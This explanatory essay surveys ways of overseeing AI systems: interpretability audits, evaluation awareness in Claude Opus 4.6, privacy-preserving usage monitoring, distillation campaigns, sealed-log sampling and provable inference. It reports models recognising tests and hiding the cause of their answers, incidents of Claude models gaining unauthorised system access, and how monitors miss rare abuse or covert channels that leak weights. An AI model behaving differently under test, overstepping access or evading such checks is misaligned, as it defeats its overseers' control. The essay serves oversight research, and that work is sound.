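A behaviour that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to find, because they normally plant it by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave conspicuous marks in the model's activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested this with 61 small models that had harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a tendency to bring up submarines. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How well the white-box tools worked still depended heavily on the training method. Quirks mixed into a normal stage of training,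 which is closer to how an accidental quirk might arise, were often harder to find.

A planted behaviour can also be unusually hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting often damages a model's general abilities. In one set of 19 models, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on those that kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore do better on an undamaged one. The two studies point to errors in opposite directions, and nobody knows which error is larger for a given benchmark.

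How much a model's internals help also depends on whether the model explains itself honestly. *Pando* (2026) compares tools on models that explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were missing or false, methods that trace which parts of the input most affected the output gave some help, but most other white-box methods did not. An auditor usually doesn't know whether a model's explanation is faithful.

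The most direct evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of these by running models on real users' prompts and looking for unexpected responses. They then changed part of each prompt and ran it again to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, which showed that the old names had misled the model.

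They next asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, and others could also use one of three tools for reading activations. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and for agents from three companies. Several of the researchers had helped invent the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

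Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A planted quirk tends to appear in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that occurs nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for anything that doesn't belong. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools' outputs mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but those from one tool, the NLA, explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the cases where a link existed.

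Most of these behaviours are mistakes and habits rather than aims, and a deep-seated aim might leave stronger traces. The test also covered only cases where changing the prompt reveals the answer, so an auditor wouldn't have needed the tools. Even so, the result is a bad sign for cases where nobody can check the answer. Success on planted behaviours shows that a tool can work, but we can't infer from it how often the tool would detect unplanned aims.

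### When the subject recognises the test

All of these audits assume that a model behaves the same way under examination as it does elsewhere. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case in which a similar assumption failed. In a study published in 2014, engineers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation.

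In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. The agency said emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The laboratory measured the exhaust directly and accurately, but only in conditions the software recognised, so repeating the test would have produced more clean results.

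Language models can also pick up signs that they are being tested, even though nobody designed them to. Sometimes a model writes that a scenario looks artificial. To find out how often a model picks up such signs without writing about them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to 50 random points in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a response as test-aware if the NLA's text for any point referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports that the share of test-aware responses was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, 26% on a well-known set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary use by people who had agreed to share their conversations.

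These percentages don't measure how often the model "believed" it was in a test, because the 50-point rule is arbitrary and some of the tool's output is made up. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the tool detected awareness less often than it appeared in the model's writing. The comparisons are more convincing. The measure generally fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic, though several of the drops were small enough to be due to chance. It also rose or fell as expected when they pushed the activations towards or away from the idea of being tested.

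None of this shows that Claude Opus 4.6 behaves worse outside tests. Showing that would require comparing its behaviour in tests it recognises with its behaviour elsewhere. Observing real use would be the closest equivalent to the road measurements, but the overseer would then have to deal with users' privacy.

Auditors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This reasoning is easy to read and often informative, but it is a kind of declaration, since it comes from the system under examination. If a model writes that it is going to mislead a grader, that is strong evidence that it intends to, but the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The NLA detected test awareness in more than 5% of responses on ten of the 16 evaluations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this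 awareness in writing.

In a simple experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while hidden instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the hidden instructions, it always gave an odd one. An auditor who read only the model's words would have missed the cause, but removing the instructions and asking again would have revealed it, which requires only black-box access.

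Karvonen and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary use. Even when they could read a model's reasoning, they often couldn't easily predict what had caused its behaviour.

### What a clean audit establishes

Cen and Alur are right that a black-box audit can prove a model misbehaved without any theory of its internals. A clean audit is weaker evidence of good behaviour the more likely the auditor was to miss a problem, and the same is true of a search for a hidden data centre that finds nothing.

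Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that models without one always pass the audit. If the audit would find the behaviour 58% of the time, the rate for the best tool in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. At 22%, the average rate for the hardest models, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. If the model always recognises an audit and behaves well during it, the chance stays at 10%. The 4.5% and 8% figures are probably optimistic, since the auditing agents had ten guesses and the behaviours were planted.

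An auditor can be more definite about how often a behaviour occurs. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no violation, the rule of three from the power-meter tests puts the violation rate for prompts of that kind below about 0.1%. A service that handles ten million such prompts a day could still produce up to 10,000 violations daily. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million prompts without a violation. The calculation holds only if the test prompts are a fair sample of real use and the model behaves the same way on them as in real use.

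After a clean behavioural audit, an overseer can say that this version of the model didn't show certain behaviours under certain conditions, and roughly how common those behaviours could be and still have gone undetected. The overseer can't say that the model has no hidden aims, or that the result holds for later versions.

Whether a clean audit is enough to release a model depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test that begins with a presumption, much as a criminal trial begins by presuming innocence. If the law presumes that a model complies, a clean audit leaves that presumption in place, but the same audit may fall well short if the law requires the developer to show that its model is safe.

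## Monitoring AI use when conversations cannot be read

An audit covers only the prompts the auditor thought to try. Once a model is on sale, every real conversation passes through the provider's computers, so the provider could learn much more than any auditor. But users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could analyse (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). People also tell chatbots things they wouldn't want a company's staff to read, and some business customers buy access on condition that the provider keeps no content.

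Even without reading a request, a provider usually knows which account sent it, who paid for it, when it arrived, how long it was and which network address it came from. The provider can also run a classifier on each conversation, for example to detect requests for malware, and keep only the result. Anthropic keeps these results even for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, and it can also store those customers' content where the law requires it or to combat misuse.

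### Summarising conversations by machine

Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, shows staff what people use Claude for without showing them the conversations. A model first reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic and language, leaving out private details. Software then turns each topic description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and groups the descriptions using a method called k-means. K-means starts with a fixed number of centre points and assigns each description to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

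Next, Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. A model then reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details. A further check removes any group whose summary still contains some. Finally, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with writing a dark comedy.

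Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. When Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real conversations are probably messier. They also checked 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries, counting anything that could identify even a 15-person business as private. They offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because the summaries are free text. A check for accidental leaks is also a poor guide to what a determined attacker could extract.

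### What grouping hides

Dropping small groups from the results protects individuals, but it also removes rare events. If 20 people ask how to grow a dangerous pathogen and the minimum group size is 50, the results omit their group.

Removing the minimum wouldn't solve the problem, because k-means puts even a unique conversation into the nearest group. If one request for a poison lands among 999 ordinary chemistry questions, and the model reads 20 of the 1,000 to write its summary, there is a 2% chance that it reads the dangerous one. Even if it did, it would probably leave the request out of the summary, because its task is to describe what the conversations have in common. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

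When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the privacy check on the summaries, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. If a group looks suspicious, designated reviewers may read the conversations. Clio helps the provider decide which conversations to read, which is much better for privacy than having staff browse at random, but it doesn't show that a provider can catch abusers without reading any.

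In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. In other cases, Clio found accounts reselling access to Claude and accounts using an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its classifiers. For each group of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often the classifiers flagged the conversations with how worrying another model rated them. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, as well as the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Because Tamkin and colleagues treated the second model's ratings as correct,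 the comparison could not reveal mistakes that both the classifiers and the second model made.

### Campaigns that show only across accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

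| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

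Anthropic also cites matching network addresses and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach in a few weeks. The prompts could look ordinary too. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which a customer might reasonably want. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. An overseer who examines one account at a time will miss this pattern, however good the test is, because the evidence is in the similarities between accounts.

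Resellers make these similarities harder to see. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic had to establish that the accounts were working together, that a particular company was behind them, and that the company wanted the answers for training. Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are good evidence of coordination, but they don't identify the company. To identify it, Anthropic relied heavily on request metadata, but it doesn't say what the metadata contained or how easily someone could have faked it. It inferred the purpose largely from the prompts. It also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A company collecting training data would be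 expected to do this, but ordinary customers also rush to try new models.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but the post contains no network addresses, account records or original prompts, and no reply from the accused companies. Anthropic says it shared technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities, who could compare them with their own records. The partners' reports could be valuable independent evidence, but Anthropic does not name the partners. Press reports by Lichtenberg (2026) and Bloomberg (*Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026) attribute the accusation to Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm it.

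Anthropic had very direct evidence because it was examining its own records. Everyone else has only Anthropic's account, and Anthropic competes with the accused and uses the case to argue for export controls. The accusation may well be true, but the public evidence isn't enough to establish it.

### Screening ten million accounts

Abusers are very rare, so a provider that tests every account can flag mostly innocent customers even if its test is accurate. Suppose that it has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to abusers, and that its test flags 90% of the abusers and 0.1% of everyone else. The test would flag 900 abusers and 9,999 innocent customers. If the provider banned every flagged account, only about 8% of the bans would be correct.

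A second check on the flagged accounts can remove most of the false flags. Suppose the first test looks for repetitive prompts and the second looks for payment details shared with known abusers. The second test catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts. If its errors are independent of the first test's, 810 abusers and about 100 innocent customers remain flagged, so 89% of the flags are correct. However, the provider now misses 190 abusers instead of 100.

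The benefit mostly disappears if the same innocent behaviour sets off both tests. Say the second test looks for machine-like timing instead. A law firm that runs thousands of contracts through the model every night would send repetitive prompts at regular intervals and fail both. If customers like this make up half of the first test's false flags, and the second test wrongly flags 1% of the other half, about 5,050 innocent accounts remain flagged and only 14% of the flags are correct. A search for hidden data centres has the same problem when the heat and the electricity use have the same innocent cause.

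### When the provider keeps no conversations

The second check is often a person who reads the flagged conversations, which is impossible if the provider hasn't kept them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that under zero data retention, the company keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law. An automated system can still examine each exchange as it happens, but OpenAI and Anthropic both say this misses abuse spread over many sessions or accounts. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without remembering something.

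Anthropic's first solution was to require business customers to let it keep their conversations for 30 days if they wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The conversations stay on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. An automated system looks for patterns across related conversations, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. The following month, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system. Customers can store the conversations in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software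 examines a rolling window of them. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff can review them.

The two designs have different weaknesses. OpenAI can use an alert to decide whether to act against a customer, but it can't check the alert against the conversations unless the customer shares them. If its alerts were no better than the first test in the account example, more than nine in ten would be wrong, and innocent customers would have to use their own records to appeal. Gogia observes that zero retention shifts the work of investigating to the customer.

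Anthropic's alerts go to people who can read the conversations, which should work well when a thief has stolen an employee's password but works badly if the customer is the abuser. The announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic would also receive the alert. Neither company explains whether its system can connect conversations from different customers, which might be necessary to detect a campaign like the ones Anthropic described in February. Anthropic approves zero-retention agreements one organisation at a time, and a network of fake accounts would probably struggle to get them, so this gap may matter less than it seems.

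Customers also have to trust that the systems work as described. When OpenAI announced its design, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not check the central claim until the company published a promised technical paper. Special hardware may eventually help by isolating the computation and letting customers verify who can access it. In November OpenAI began a closed test of such a system, called Private Inference, according to the Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). By then Anthropic had opened a test version of its own safeguards to business customers. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on this kind of infrastructure, still lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

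### Looking for autonomous AI from public traces

People outside the AI companies can't see accounts, payments or alerts, so they must rely on public information. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether public traces could reveal an AI system acting outside human control. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information).

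They rated three kinds of behaviour by how feasible it would be to detect an autonomous AI from them. Timing got a low rating because an AI that can work around the clock can also add random delays or keep office hours. Decision-making got a medium rating because a single step usually looks the same whoever takes it. A whole attack may reveal more, since human attackers often buy stolen passwords or tools from other criminals, whereas an AI might do everything itself.

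The experts gave output a high rating. They expected an autonomous AI to do far more than a task requires, such as disguising an entire program where a human attacker would disguise one function. They also expected it to use state-level skill on trivial targets.

The rating for output seems too high. A person who tells an AI agent to disguise an entire program will get the same excessive thoroughness, so it may show that an AI did the work but not whether anyone was controlling it. One interviewee, a software engineer, thought it would be "futile" to try to tell agents from humans by their technical traces.

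Bollinger and colleagues favour flagging anything unlike normal activity, as Kimpson did with AI chips. But a security engineer they interviewed described years of trying to automate this and said "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written signatures of known threats had worked better, but nobody can write a reliable signature for a rogue AI without known cases to base it on.

The most informative traces are also hard to access because they are in companies' internal logs. A model running entirely on its operator's own hardware leaves almost nothing for outsiders to see. One interviewee recommended monitoring traffic to the few providers that run the most capable models, but so much legitimate software now contacts them that traffic volume alone is weak evidence.

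Bollinger and colleagues are more optimistic about conversations that users publish after an AI system has behaved badly. The Loss of Control Observatory has documented hundreds of incidents this way. If the transcripts are genuine, they can show that a behaviour happens, but not how often, because people are more likely to share a strange conversation than an ordinary one.

Bollinger and colleagues call their ratings "working assessments" and say researchers should revise them as evidence accumulates. The ratings for timing, decisions and output rest on interviews with only three of the experts, and when the paper came out in June there were no confirmed cases to test them on. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Researchers could use cases like these to learn which traces an outsider would have seen,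 if the companies involved release enough of their logs.

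## Checking sealed records at random in place of open access

An AI company that refuses to publish its logs could seal them, so that it can't alter them later, and let an overseer open a few at random. The overseer would learn much more than an outsider can, and the company would reveal much less than in an open inspection. Arms inspectors use the term "managed access" for inspections with agreed limits like these. Managed access requires a way to test a secret object or file without exposing it, a problem arms controllers have worked on for decades with nuclear warheads.

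### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

Suppose a state brings a closed container to a dismantling plant and declares that it holds a warhead. If the container holds scrap, the state keeps a warhead that inspectors have counted as destroyed. The inspectors can't open the container, but plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons that pass through the walls.

An attribute measurement checks for properties that any warhead of a given kind should have. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one that checked whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold. Weapons-grade meant less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, a ratio that can be measured from the plutonium's gamma rays. A state could pass by substituting a large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium for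 a warhead, but it would then have to give up that plutonium.

A template measurement compares the item's radiation with a recording from a known warhead of the same type. It is harder to fool because the item has to match the whole recording, but a detailed recording can reveal the warhead's design.

Both kinds of measurement therefore need an information barrier, a device that takes the full reading but shows only a green or red light. The host worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host can make it turn green at will. One precaution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Researchers at Princeton built theirs around the 6502, a simple 1970s processor used in the Apple II, whose designers had no reason to plant a back door that could be used to deceive warhead inspectors.

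In 2014 Alexander Glaser of Princeton and two colleagues proposed a method that never records the secret. Inspectors send neutrons through the warhead into a set of detectors that the host has preloaded with hidden counts. If a real warhead would add 300 counts at one detector and 700 at another, the host preloads them with 700 and 300. Both then read about 1,000, and the inspectors learn only that the item matched the template. To stop the host from loading detectors to suit a fake, the inspectors randomly choose which set to use on the template and which on the item. A host who tries this has at least a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and at least a 99.9% chance over ten rounds. Early experiments used blocks of ordinary metal.

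None of these methods can show that the template is a real warhead. If the state supplies a fake at the start, every matching fake will pass. Inspectors could take the template from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, because a state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the state's motives. A state that expected the visit might accept the risk, and nobody has found a measurement that can establish whether the template is real.

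The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and an SS-25's canister could have concealed an SS-20. American inspectors measured the neutrons outside the canister and compared them with reference measurements of both missiles. Three warheads produce a different neutron pattern from one. The inspectors only had to tell two known missiles apart, and a neutron count revealed little about either design.

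### Sealing a record

A company can seal a computer file with a cryptographic commitment. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, often 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The company gives the overseer the string at the start and shows the file later only if the overseer asks for it. The overseer then recomputes the string to check that the file hasn't changed.

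A short record needs extra protection. If it contains only the word "training" or "serving", the overseer could hash both words and see which one matches, so the company adds a long random number to the record before hashing it.

One string can also cover a million records. The company hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string remains. To open one record, it reveals the record and about 20 other hashes, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

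A commitment prevents later changes, but a record that was false when the company sealed it is still false.

### How many records to open

If a share f of the records is false and the overseer opens n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false, 299 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are false, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks. The total number of records hardly matters, so 299 checks work about as well on a hundred million records as on a hundred thousand. Sampling is very good at exposing habitual falsification but very likely to miss an isolated case. If one record in a million is false, 299 checks have about a 0.03% chance of finding one.

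The formula requires a random choice that the company can't predict when it seals the records. Otherwise, the company could falsify only the records that nobody will open. If the overseer chose freely, it could pick the records that hold the most valuable secrets. The two sides can avoid both problems by drawing the random number together, so that neither can steer the result. Each commits to a secret number, both then reveal theirs, and a fixed rule combines the two.

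The overseer also needs a test that recognises false records. If the test recognises only half of the false records, the overseer needs 598 checks instead of 299 to detect a false share of 1%. False alarms also become more likely with more checks, as they do with an athlete's repeated blood tests. If the test wrongly fails one honest record in a thousand, 299 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false mismatch. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray.

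Even a modest detection rate may deter a government that needs to keep its cheating secret. Cankaya, who wrote this working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, borrows the idea of a covert adversary from cryptography. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If each monthly audit has a 10% chance of catching an ongoing violation, the chance of catching it within two years is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%.

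### Taps on the cables

Random checks can't reveal work that a company leaves out of its records. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose to make the records complete by tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash all the data passing through and send only the hashes to the overseer, while the company stores the data itself. Later, the overseer picks a random sample of the hashes, and the company must bring the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there re-run the declared work to check whether the same prompt and model give the same answer. The overseer learns whether the answers match but doesn't see the conversation or the model's weights.

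Each side would suspect any device the other had built, so the design uses optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre without any electronics. The company can watch the line to the overseer and confirm that it carries only hashes, and the overseer can check that the company hasn't tampered with them. The two sides therefore don't have to agree on a chip that both trust.

The overseer can't tell from a hash whether it covers, for example, a customer's answer or part of a maintenance file. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the forum version of Cankaya's draft, suggests that the company supply a manifest that matches hashes to files. The manifest is the company's own declaration, but the overseer can test it by checking the files behind some of the hashes.

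A cheat could also hide information in parts of the traffic that the hashes don't cover, such as unused fields in a packet's header or the gaps between packets. The device therefore overwrites those fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. If a field has to be random, the two sides draw its value jointly. A more serious leak remains in the answers. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so a re-run sometimes gives a different word, and the check has to tolerate this. A company could choose among the tolerated words to encode a hidden message.

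Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the leak is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

In the worst case, where every chip is busy and the cheat controls every answer, a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) could leave the building in about 2.3 days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a thousand bits a day.

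Making the computation exactly reproducible would close most of the gap. Engineers can already do this for a fixed combination of hardware, software and batch size. Doing it across a whole data centre would be much harder, because one irreproducible component could prevent a match and any software update might introduce one.

Even a perfect tap at the boundary would only make it hard to get large results out. Secret work could continue inside, and it might need to send out very little. The tap also works only if the cables are the only exit, so the overseer needs guards and sensors to rule out hidden radios. Nobody has built the device yet. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, roughly 2,500 times too slow for one typical data-centre link, though Cankaya and colleagues point to commercial equipment that does similar jobs at full speed.

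### Measuring what a re-run cannot explain

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also records commitments to a cluster's traffic and challenges random outputs. It doesn't require a perfect match. The overseer asks how well a permitted computation on the same inputs would have predicted each token of the output, because the better the prediction, the less room there is for a hidden message. The standard measure from information theory is

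unexplained bits = −log₂(probability that the re-run gives to the token)

A token to which the re-run assigned a 99% probability leaves about 0.014 bits unexplained, and one assigned 50% leaves 1 bit. An average of 0.1 bits corresponds to a typical probability of about 93%.

This lets the two sides negotiate a limit instead of deciding whether two computations match. If better re-runs cut the average from 0.1 to 0.001 bits, the terabyte model in the example would take about 230 days to leak instead of 2.3, and it might be out of date by then. Under the proposal, the company could keep the re-run confidential by performing it inside an enclosure that the overseer controls, or by letting the overseer perform it inside one that the company controls. The company could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The proposal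 includes a plan for a prototype but no results from one.

### Verifying a slowdown from company logs

A government that wanted to slow AI development might not want to wait for new hardware. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026), Dean and Larsen suggest checking how AI companies divide the computing they already have. In their example, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66% of its computing on making AI more capable. Under a slowdown, that share falls to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

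Each company would log the chip-hours, chip type, time and user or owner for every piece of work. It would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, and AI classifiers and staff would sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

The published report would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that the company had classed as harmless. Projects that use more computing would be more likely to appear. If 10% of the supposedly harmless computing is really capabilities research, 30 draws have a 96% chance of including some of it. If the share is 2%, the chance falls to 45%. Somebody still has to recognise the research from its description, and Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely.

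They argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a reported 20% could really be 26%. An overseer could still tell this apart from 66%, but could not enforce a 20% limit very precisely.

The 6% is an estimate that Dean and Larsen argue for, and no audit has tested it. It depends on honest labels, on a log that covers all the computing the company uses, including any it rents or borrows elsewhere, and on fair ratios for converting different chips to one unit. Dean and Larsen worry about the labels and the log's coverage, because staff under pressure could move work outside the log or stretch a definition without telling an outright lie. Where customers have zero-data-retention agreements, the log contains no transcripts,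 so the auditor would have less evidence if a friendly company did research through a customer account.

Committing to each day's log would stop a company from rewriting it before an audit, but the company could still mislabel the work that day. Dean and Larsen therefore want legal penalties for false reports. They would first put the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires from AI developers, and later move them into financial disclosures or direct regulation.

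### Proving which model wrote a reply

Customers and outside evaluators often want to know only whether a particular model produced a particular reply. Statistical identity tests can suggest an answer over many replies, but a cryptographic proof can settle the question for a single reply. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare.

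The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. After answering a request, it generates a proof that the committed weights produced the reply. Anyone with the commitment, the request and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Proofs of this kind are much more sensitive than random sampling. The provider has to record the intermediate numbers of the computation, which satisfy simple equations if it is correct. Opening a few of them would almost certainly miss one false step among a billion. The provider therefore encodes the numbers as a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a single false step spoils the encoding almost everywhere. With a degree of a billion and 10³⁸ possible points, a check at one random point misses the error with a probability of at most

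10⁹ ÷ 10³⁸ = 10⁻²⁹

Adding random numbers to the encoding keeps the weights secret, which matters because even small disclosures add up. *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system without this protection and estimates that the system's proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 18.8 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The provider also has to commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and must be repeated after roughly 16 million requests.

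Generating proofs takes about 70 to 95 times as much chip time as normal computation. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, the normal computation in this comparison is reading a prompt. Writing a reply usually takes more chip time per token, so the multiple for a long reply might be lower. One chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method that shares the Meta model's name, cites 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. The faster rate presumably comes from proving many requests together. Both are large improvements on VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

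The proof covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, and often choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point computation matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check that proves less.

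FlashProve also handles only about 750 words of context and one family of model designs, and it reveals the model's architecture. Infobae adds that the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal mathematics and the running code all describe the same system.

Even a flawless proof would link a reply only to a commitment. Someone would still have to establish that the commitment belongs to the advertised model, or to the one that safety evaluators tested. This is the template problem again, but it is easier to solve here because evaluators could demand proofs during their own tests and publish the commitment they checked those proofs against. The proof also wouldn't show whether the model is safe or what else the provider's chips were doing.

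Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove the floating-point computation that services actually run by checking a random sample of its steps within a rounding tolerance. A hash of the sealed record picks the sample, so the provider could secretly make many slightly different records until the sample missed its false steps. Song therefore takes a large sample. If half of the work is false, the chance that 105 checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would still have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success, less than one in a trillion.

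That confidence applies only when a provider cheats on at least half of the work. Under the default settings, a provider could skip 49% of the computation in every reply and still pass. Detecting a provider that skips 10% would take 2,073 checks in total instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song, who works independently, tested the method mainly on small models. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, proving a reply took about 103 times as long as writing it, so Song suggests proving only about 1% of replies.

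### Comparing the three routes by trust

| Route | What the overseer must trust | What the company must trust | What a pass covers |
|---|---|---|---|
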